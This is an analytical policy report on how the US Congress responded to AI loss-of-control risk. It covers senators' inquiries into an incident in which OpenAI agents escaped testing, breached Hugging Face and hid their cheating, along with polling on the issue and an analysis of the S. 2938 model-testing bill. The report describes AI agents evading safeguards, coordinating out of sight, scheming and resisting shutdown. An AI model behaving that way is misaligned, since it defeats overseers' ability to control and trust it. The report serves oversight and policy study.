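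The executive branch had not entirely given up on controlling frontier models. Officially, it relied on voluntary review, but it had used export controls to take two leading models off the market in a day. The senators accepted that the government might have had a real security reason, but they objected to a process that companies could not predict and argued that it could push customers toward Chinese models.

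They asked for answers to nine sets of questions within 30 days, including which laws the administration was using, who made the decisions and how a company could appeal. They also wanted Congress to write the review process into law. One sentence of the letter supported action against both misuse by adversaries and "misalignment in the models themselves", so they had loss of control in mind as well as weaponization. But the letter, which no Republican signed, is better evidence of support for a clear legal process than for stricter rules, because a senator could have signed it out of fear of AI, sympathy for Anthropic or a wish to restrain President Trump.

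### Hawley and Blumenthal

Hawley opened his investigation into AI testing with a letter dated September 9. He chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management. The chairmanship allowed him to investigate but gave him little influence over AI legislation in the Commerce Committee.

Hawley gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions and provide documents. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically after its researchers learned that the agents had gone rogue, and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report. He also cited Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* quotes his plan to investigate "the existential risk of new AI products" along with the hack.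 He asked for internal communications, the reasons for executives' decisions, and who would be liable when AI goes rogue.

OpenAI's own account gave some support to the charge of recklessness. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. The company said it had not understood the implications then, and it resumed cybersecurity evaluations in July. The internal messages mattered because they could show who knew what, which partly determines whether the company was reckless or merely careless.

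Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman the same day with seven questions, asking for answers by September 24 (Blumenthal, 2026). He spent more of his letter on whether outsiders could catch the next incident. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3 and disclosed that it was "less monitorable". Blumenthal asked why the company had released it only weeks after agents were caught evading its safeguards. He also asked what OpenAI had done to find out whether technical changes in Astra would make its reasoning harder to oversee. Other questions covered earlier escapes, the public websites agents had used to coordinate, and when the board's safety committee had learned of the problem.

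Both senators complained that OpenAI had limited what the outside investigators could see. Blumenthal, relying on *The New York Times*, wrote that they had received data from one week. Casar had written that they had six days of supervised access and could examine events from June 26 to July 13. The difference shows how much members depended on secondhand information. Blumenthal's footnotes include posts on X and a discussion on the forum Hacker News. These are weak sources for a Senate inquiry, but no federal law required OpenAI to give him better ones.

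The letters overlap enough to suggest that Hawley, a populist Republican, and Blumenthal, a liberal Democrat, were worried about much the same thing. They differ mainly in emphasis. Hawley focused more on past decisions and on making companies pay for damage, and Blumenthal on audits and the safety of the next model. Blumenthal used his letter to promote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced together in 2025, so the separate letters are not evidence of a rift. Hawley could act as a chair, while Blumenthal signed simply as a senator, and each could expect his own headlines.

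Still, the senators gave up some leverage by writing separately. OpenAI received two sets of questions with deadlines a week apart, and there was no sign that the senators would act together if it refused to answer. On September 10, a third senator, Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member of Hawley's subcommittee, would have been the most useful Democratic partner for a possible subpoena, but press accounts do not name him as a signer.

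Ogles had signed a letter with a Democrat almost six weeks before Hawley became involved, so the pressure on OpenAI was already bipartisan, although The Next Web credited Hawley with making it so. Hawley added a formal investigation by a member of the majority. The letters also suggest that members ask for less when they write jointly with the other party. Ogles and Ramirez asked for very little in their joint letter, while Hawley and Blumenthal wrote separately and asked for a lot. With only a few letters to compare, this difference may be a coincidence, or may simply reflect how much more the public knew by September.

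### What OpenAI gave them

In a short public statement responding to the senators, OpenAI called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and pointed to the report it had already published. If the company later answered Hawley or Blumenthal in writing, neither side appears to have made the answers public.

TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run also remained on hold. The announcement came after Vermont independent Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action, but OpenAI also had a serious security failure to fix, which gave it its own reason to slow down. Sanders then arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, with the AI pioneer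 Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI on September 30, the day before his deadline. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Hawley does not seem to have followed up with a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had announced on August 24 that Steve Marshall, the state's Republican attorney general, was subpoenaing OpenAI over the same incident, a step no one in Congress had taken.

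Without Altman, senators heard about the incident mainly from outsiders. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that about 700 agents had helped compromise Hugging Face, and that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. Kim worried that companies might never report many such incidents. Hawley returned to liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told him that existing negligence and product-liability law might cover some cases. He urged senators to consider strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if nobody could prove it was careless.

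The senators disagreed about China, but not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage unless China slowed down too, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would leave AI agents uncontrolled. He asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. Researchers had seen reasoning that people could not interpret in an OpenAI model the year before, and he told Gallego that they had no reliable way to monitor it.

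## How many members took the risk seriously, by party

The members who asked at hearings about loss of control, or signed letters about it, were self-selected and may not resemble the rest of Congress. An estimate of how common their concern was has to cover all 535 voting members, including those who said nothing.

### A count of members' public statements

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a one-person amateur project posted on the forum LessWrong on January 16, 2026, used AI models to assess members' views. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival), and how far competition with China shaped their views. The project plotted these scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that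 follows Congress, to look for a party split. Repeating it would cost about $300.

Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, or 28 percent of Congress. Among the rest, the AGI scores had no obvious relation to ideology. The existential risk scores were mostly noise, but most of the highest scorers were Democrats. Members of both parties talked about China, and the most conservative were more likely to treat China as the only thing that mattered.

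The author concluded that roughly 20 members were "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously. The published list has 21 names, each with a label indicating whether the member also worries about safety. The percentages below are shares of all 535 members.

| | Democrats and independents | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took AGI seriously | 11 (2.1%) | 10 (1.9%) | 21 (3.9%) |
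| Also voiced safety concerns | 10 (1.9%) | 4 (0.7%) | 14 (2.6%) |
| Did not clearly do so | 1 (0.2%) | 6 (1.1%) | 7 (1.3%) |

The parties were almost equally aware of AGI but differed in what they feared about it. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan is the one Democrat without a safety label, and the author describes her as mostly concerned about losing a race to China. The author gives much the same description of the six Republicans without the label: Rick Crawford, Brett Guthrie, Bruce Westerman, Nancy Mace, Eric Burlison and Pete Ricketts.

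The count of four Republicans is generous because two of them have qualified safety labels. Mike Rounds is labeled "somewhat" concerned and Dan Crenshaw "maybe", while Josh Hawley and Nathaniel Moran have unqualified labels. Two Democrats, Chris Murphy and Don Beyer, also have qualified labels. Excluding all four members with qualified labels leaves eight Democrats and independents and two Republicans, a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1.

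The numbers are small enough that a few members' careers can affect the difference between the parties. The author notes that three of the members strongest on AI safety have some technical background. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning. All three are Democrats. The author takes this as a sign that people who know the technology fear it, but did not check how many members with similar training are unworried.

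### How far to trust the list

Machine scoring is noisy, as the author admits. A model asked to rate a politician from 0 to 100 may give a different answer each time. To reduce this noise, the author averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability GPT-4o gave it. If GPT-4o gave 30 and 90 equal probability, for example, the score would be 60. Averaging makes the scores steadier, but it doesn't help if the model misjudges a member's position or if Claude missed the relevant speech. The author checked many of the quotes, found at least one minor mistake, and thought the scores they spot-checked were reasonable.

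The list matches the hearing transcripts fairly well. It includes Raja Krishnamoorthi, Jill Tokuda and Moran, three of the four members who raised loss of control directly at the China committee's June 2025 hearing. It omits both the fourth, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican who asked whether his computer could turn on him, and Scott Perry, who had raised similar fears at the Oversight Committee. Adding these two would bring the number of Republicans to 12, six of them with safety concerns. The label for Burlison, "only concerned" about China, also seems too strong, since he had asked at a hearing how anyone could give values to AI.

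These omissions are defensible, since a member can worry about a misbehaving chatbot without thinking about AGI, but they make the list a poor measure of concern about catastrophic risk as a whole. Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, who all backed the 2024 bill on extreme weapons risks, were still in the Senate but are not on the list. For the existential risk score, the author told GPT-4o to look for people who saw a risk to humanity and "not just the US", so a senator afraid of a biological attack on an American city could score low. The study therefore probably undercounts concern about weaponization, perhaps more among Republicans, who often discussed AI as a national security problem.

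It also covers only what members said in public. One commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI*, who had recently started working in policy, warned that public statements can differ from how members vote. Some of the 151 members without quotes may have been worried in private, or may have had nothing to gain by talking about AI.

The study came about six months before the Hugging Face incident became public. In August, 29 House Democrats signed Greg Casar's letter asking about loss of control, more than the whole list contains from both parties. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals because they feared that developers would lose control of frontier models. The 4 percent figure is best read as a rough estimate for the period before the incident, and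 it is almost certainly too low for the end of the year.

### Other counts

A journalist's count from June 2026 looks much more partisan. Anusha Mathur collected public statements and bills for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* and sorted 256 members into "critical", "positive" and "mixed". (Her breakdown of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents adds up to 255.) Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and fewer than 15 percent were critical. Nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15 percent were positive.

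Unlike the forum author, Mathur asked the members whether she had classified them correctly. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Many Democratic offices objected to being called critical, and the final count had a dozen fewer Democrats in that category than her first version. If they had stayed there, close to 70 percent of Democrats would have been classified as critical, about the same as the share of Republicans classified as positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was *very* positive. Democrats may have been more critical in public than they wanted to appear in a database, or Mathur's first reading may have been too crude. She calls her method inherently subjective.

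The two counts are compatible because they measure different things. A Democrat could be "critical" because of privacy, chatbots or the electricity bills that people blame on data centers, without having thought about loss of control. Sponsoring a bill to preserve state AI laws was enough to suggest the label. A Republican who is excited about AI may still fear what China could do with it. The NOTUS figures are better evidence about who would vote for regulation than about who fears a catastrophe.

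Scholars have mostly measured something other than how many members of each party took the risk seriously. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate Judiciary Committee's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, but it groups testimony by theme to find shared ideas about AI, and the hearings took place in the previous Congress. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and finds that AI and work is a new area of party conflict. That finding fits Mathur's account of Congress but doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats differ over catastrophic risk.

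### Who put their names on bills

Cosponsor counts, a second measure of concern, are low. Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit models for government testing, had one cosponsor in December 2025, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page in the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker. The bill's two sponsors, one from each party, made up only 2 percent of the Senate. Five senators backed the weapons-risk bill of 2024: two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent.

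The forum list includes five senators with at least some concern about safety. Three of them, Bernie Sanders, Murphy and Rounds, had not joined Hawley and Blumenthal on the bill. They may have shared the sponsors' fear but disliked the bill's approach, or the sponsors may not have tried hard to recruit them. A low number of cosponsors is therefore weak evidence of indifference, though it shows that the bill had no visible coalition in its first months.

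Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills as of February, lists the bills' lead sponsors but not their full cosponsor totals. Of the 17 bills under "Restrictions on Developers", Republicans alone led ten, Democrats alone led four, and members of both parties led three. Hawley co-led two of those three. Six of the Republicans' ten bills were about China or other foreign adversaries. Judging by Steptoe's summaries, none of the 17 was about loss of control. These figures understate cooperation, since a bill with Republican leaders can have Democratic cosponsors, but they support the forum author's finding that Republicans thought about AI largely in terms of China.

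The tracker also shows that Republicans backed narrower bills on AI dangers. Jay Obernolte in the House and Chuck Grassley in the Senate led the bill to protect AI workers who report dangers. August Pfluger of Texas sponsored a bill requiring yearly assessments of how terrorists might use generative AI, and the House passed it in November 2025.

### What voters told pollsters

The party gap among voters depends heavily on the question. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In July 2026 results from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), the share who thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society ranged only from 84 to 87 percent among Republicans, Democrats and independents.

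A partisan gap appears when pollsters ask how strongly people feel. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked "How concerned are you about AI", and the share answering "very" was 21 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Including those who were "somewhat concerned", the totals were 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans, an 11-point gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which drew on a September survey by The Economist/YouGov (2026), found a similar difference over whether the risks were "very serious".

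The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Majorities in both parties chose "too little".

| Pollster and date | Sample | Answer | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | US adults | More concerned than excited | 51% | – | 50% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 42% | 28% |
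| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| The Economist/YouGov, September 2026 | 1,401 registered voters | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |

None of these questions is specifically about catastrophe, but in June 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 adult citizens about AI causing the end of the human race. Forty-three percent were very or somewhat concerned, up from 37 percent in March. The party difference seems to be recent. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

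In the same month, 73 percent of adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This does not show a rise from 43 percent, because "could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than "causing the end". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also asked whether people feared humans using AI to harm humanity more than autonomous AI agents doing so. They did, by 52 to 33 percent, so the public, like the 2024 Senate bill, put misuse ahead of loss of control.

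In that poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9 percent opposed it. Republicans are roughly 30 percent of adults, so even if every opponent were a Republican, about two thirds of Republicans would not have opposed it.

Voters' concern was less partisan than members' statements. The largest party gaps in the table are between 20 and 25 points, while Mathur's figures put Democrats in Congress about 45 points ahead of Republicans in criticism of AI. The comparison is rough because voters answered set questions, while members chose what to talk about. But only 9 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had regulated AI too much, while the Republican members Mathur interviewed mostly wanted light regulation. Voters did not clearly trust either party more on AI. In an April poll of 1,001 registered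 voters by Fox News (2026), they preferred Democrats to Republicans by 51 to 46 percent, which was within the margin of error. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters reported by The Washington Times (2026), a third called both parties inadequate on AI.

Members had little electoral reason to respond, at least before the Hugging Face incident. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, about 27 percent thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

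## The bill to make developers submit models for government testing

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. The binding parts of the 2024 Senate bill had covered only weapons risks, and the new bill added loss of control. It would create a compulsory version of the classified testing program that Mark Beall had asked for at the China committee's hearing in June.

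Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee, where the bill is pending, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). The sponsors were still pressing for a vote that September, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

S. 2938 covers more dangers than the 2024 bill but gives the government less power to act on them. Several press accounts missed the second point.

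### Which models the bill covers

The bill's text applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the main threshold in President Biden's order. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is:

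6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

This model is just over the bill's threshold. Training it on 16 trillion tokens instead would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and none of the bill's requirements would apply, although the two models would probably be equally dangerous.

The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, which in many large models are a small part of the total. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

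Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that computation is easier to observe than a model's abilities, but that better algorithms can make models more capable without a matching increase in computation. A fixed computation threshold would therefore exclude increasingly dangerous models as methods improve. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law, which would normally require 60 Senate votes again. The department would need the same approval to raise the threshold if computing became so cheap that ordinary products exceeded it.

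### Which dangers it covers

The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure, and weaponization by a hostile country, a foreign terrorist group or "another adversary" of the government. It isn't clear that a lone American criminal would count as an adversary. This gap is probably minor, because the department would also have to report to Congress on models' "weaponization potential", whoever the user is.

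The bill defines loss of control as any of seven kinds of behavior. Some are serious, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or pursuing goals that the designers did not intend. Others are everyday faults, as when a system "deviates from rules" set by its operators or works beyond the scope they intended. An airline's chatbot that gave a customer a recipe would arguably meet this definition. Only the last of the seven mentions harm to humanity. None requires that the operators be unable to correct or stop the system, which is what separates losing control from an ordinary malfunction.

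The bill's broad definition of an adverse incident would not make companies liable for trivial incidents, since the bill attaches no penalty to them. But if nearly every model sometimes breaks a rule, nearly every model would have a high likelihood of an adverse incident, and that figure would do little to help Congress identify the dangerous ones. The department could fix this by reporting each type of behavior separately.

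Scheming has a narrower definition. It means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities or trying to subvert oversight.

The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that meets three conditions or could easily be modified to meet them. It must be able to work autonomously for long stretches on broad objectives. It must match or exceed human performance across most tasks, a level many people would call AGI. It must also potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

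The sponsors said less about these dangers in public than the bill's text might suggest. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, Hawley spoke of national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal spoke of infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned loss of control or superintelligence. But a memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* put loss of control and weaponization first, so the senators were not hiding their purpose. They may have thought jobs and civil liberties would attract more support.

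The bill also covers those subjects, though clumsily. One type of adverse incident is a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Read literally, the "and" means an AI system would have to erode all three for the incident to count.

### What developers would have to do

A covered developer would have to participate in the Energy Department's program and give the Secretary, on request, any materials the program needed. These could include the model's code, weights, training data and design details. A developer that did not do both could not sell the model or give outsiders access to it, including by publishing its weights.

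The fine for breaking any of these rules is at least $1 million a day. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model refuses to hand over the weights and starts selling access the same day, it owes at least $30 million after 30 days. If it refuses 20 days before the release, it owes at least $50 million by 30 days after the release, because refusing is a violation even if the model never goes on sale.

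S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. Biometric Update considered the fine high enough to deter even the largest companies, though it is doubtful that the minimum would, since it comes to $365 million a year and a leading model can earn billions. The 2024 bill capped the fine for most violations at $1 million a day. It also included prison terms, which Hawley and Blumenthal left out of S. 2938.

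These rules do not depend on how well the model does in testing. A company that handed over everything required could release its model immediately after receiving a report that it deceives its operators and helps terrorists, and the department would have no power under the bill to stop the release.

Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not go on sale until it met "required safety criteria", and referred to "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* more accurately reported that release would depend on compliance with the program. Even Hawley's press release slightly overstated the duty. It said developers would submit information before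 deployment, but the bill requires them to submit materials only when the Secretary asks.

The 2024 bill would have let officials prohibit a model's release. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much weaker than either bill and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

| | 2024 Senate bill | S. 2938 (2025) | Executive order (June 2026) |
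|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers tested for | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear, radiological | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization and others | Cyber |
| Who leads | New Commerce Department office | Energy Department | National Security Agency and others |
| Must developers cooperate? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, if the developer has not reduced the risk enough | Only if the developer does not cooperate | Not under this order |
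| Main fine | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day | None |

### Where the drafting falls short

The bill's vagueness about cooperation helps explain the misreadings. It does not define "participate in the program". It directs the department to offer testing but sets no deadline for finishing a test, no limit on how many requests the Secretary can make, and no procedure for a company to contest a fine. An unfriendly Secretary could insist that a developer was not participating until its tests were complete, then take months to finish them. A court might reject that interpretation, but the company could lose months of sales in the meantime. The 2024 bill, though severe, gave officials 90 days to finish a review.

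A second weakness is that the release ban doesn't cover models used inside the company. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model for its own coding or research. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, supports the bill but criticizes this gap. It argues that superintelligence would be dangerous even before a company used it internally, and that developers should have to disclose information before training begins.

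This criticism is right about the ban but probably too harsh on the bill as a whole. Developers must hand over materials whether or not they release a model, and the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that is taking steps to start a training run. The Secretary could therefore ask for the weights of a model that the company had no plans to sell. But the Secretary would first have to know about the model, and S. 2938, unlike Biden's order, does not require companies to report large training runs.

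In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, the agents escaped during OpenAI's own testing, so a ban on releasing models to outsiders would not by itself have prevented the break-in. The Energy Department could have demanded information about the agents, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the escape. S. 2938 would therefore have helped less than Blumenthal implied when he promoted it in his letter to OpenAI.

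The bill's timing provisions are also carelessly drafted. The bill has no separate starting date, so the duties and the release ban would presumably apply as soon as the president signed it, while the department would have 90 days to create the program. Until it did, companies already selling access to covered models would have no program to participate in. The program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the expiry clause mentions only the program, not the duties or the ban. Courts would probably let the duties lapse with the program. A committee could fix both faults in a few lines at markup.

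### The tests, the plan and nationalization

The program's tests would have to match or exceed the techniques people are expected to use to get around a model's safeguards. The department would arrange independent assessments where feasible, give each developer a formal report, and develop nonbinding recommendations for containing dangerous models.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to continuously monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. It would also have to suggest any new agency or funding that the oversight might need, and assess whether the tested systems could copy themselves, automate AI development or threaten humanity's existence. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year.

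If the department took all 90 days to set up the program, it would have 270 days left to test models and write the plan. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding. The schedule looks unrealistic, given that CAISI and the company Scale AI announced a testing partnership in February 2025 and took 20 months to publish their first benchmark, which covered only chemistry.

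The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization" (possible government ownership of AI companies or their systems). The bill would not give the government that power, but a second *Reason* article claimed that Hawley wanted developers to submit models "for potential nationalization" before receiving permission to deploy them. MIRI welcomed the clause as a sign that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously. The clause is hard to explain otherwise, because senators who only wanted to look tough on technology companies could have left it out.

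At least one Republican besides Hawley took up this approach. Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released in March 2026 and nearly 300 pages long, would also have the Energy Department study nationalization, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), which attacked the draft as a threat to American technological leadership. The Free State Foundation (2026), another critic, reported that the draft would create a testing program in the department and have it develop licensing requirements.

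### Should the Energy Department or CAISI do the testing?

Neither sponsor explained the choice of the Energy Department in his public statement, but there is a good case for it. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has secure facilities and scientists who can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous. Assessing the worst risks well requires testers to discuss weapons in detail and store their results securely. Biometric Update also cites the department's experience in national security research and its supercomputers, which are among the most capable in the world.

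CAISI, on the other hand, has already tested frontier models and has agreements with their developers, and it can draw on NIST's expertise in measurement. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one example of CAISI's work, a benchmark called DualChem. It has 600 chemistry questions that someone might ask for good or bad reasons, and it measures how much a model helps a novice. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right. The best got about 67 percent. Models usually answered a question even when they recognized that it might have a harmful use. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find them.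 The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. CAISI can evidently work on weapons risks even though it is not a weapons agency, at least when it has a capable partner.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the center received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The US center had stopped publishing its research. In April the administration had hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the center without a permanent head.

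The center's staff were also informally reporting to the White House, and critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry. In October, Reuters had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

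Moving the tests to the Energy Department would not remove this political risk. The president can fire the Energy Secretary too, and S. 2938 does not protect the program's staff or require the program to publish anything. The bill would require reports to Congress. CAISI has no comparable legal duty, but Congress could give it one. S. 3952, a bill from Indiana Republican Todd Young, would establish CAISI in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

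The administration preferred a third agency for cyber risks, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The order's section on testing names the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, only as someone to consult, and does not name the Energy Secretary. In August, an official announced that the details were final but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system could miss risks if major developers declined to take part or if reviews were too short.

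The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI developers for money. S. 2938 would give the Energy Department a similar double role, though the bill's clause on independent assessments would partly offset this. Most of the department's own national laboratories are federally funded research centers, however, and if they did the assessments, they would be less independent of the department than of the companies.

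Two proposals would share the work among several bodies. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October 2026 that would have NIST set standards and leave testing to the government and outside groups. An aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while an outside tester might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies jointly set AI hazard levels, modeled partly on the department's categories for nuclear facilities.

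This division of labor seems better than giving all the work to either agency. The Energy Department has a clear advantage in nuclear weapons and in classified work generally, but expertise in nuclear weapons does not help much in detecting a model that hides its abilities. Either agency would need more money and a legal right to the models, and S. 2938 provides only the legal right.

### Objections and replies

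Reason complained that the bill would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products, and that America would lose its lead in AI as a result. The cost is probably modest for the few companies that can afford to train models above the threshold, since they already test their models and several share them with CAISI voluntarily. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, though this doesn't mean it wanted compulsory testing. Chemical Facility Security News expected industry opposition to be a serious obstacle to S. 2938. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for developers to disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risks before a release, but Biometric Update notes that he did not endorse this bill.

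Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason reported. That misdescribes the text, because the department could not reject a model for being dangerous. It is more persuasive as a prediction of how officials would behave, given the missing deadlines and the vague duty to participate. Chemical Facility Security News made a milder version of this prediction. It accepted that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power, but called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. The sponsors would find it hard to deny that the bill could lead to regulation, since it orders the department to recommend licensing requirements, which Congress would still have to enact.

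One could reply to Ball that a veto already exists. LawAI, a legal research organization, argued that the Commerce Department abruptly created a de facto licensing regime when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, and that federal legislation was now urgently needed. This is a good argument for having some law, but a weaker one for S. 2938. The bill would add new duties without limiting the department's use of export controls, so a company could comply fully with the testing program and still suddenly lose its product.

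Industry's most practical objection is that a government copy of a leading model's weights, which are among its developer's most valuable assets, would give spies a second place to steal them. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about the June order, which would also collect sensitive model details in federal systems. That order makes the government's access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider threats. S. 2938 has no equivalent, although the Energy Department has experience guarding secrets. The bill doesn't forbid testing models on the developer's own computers, which might avoid much of the danger, but the Secretary could insist on a copy.

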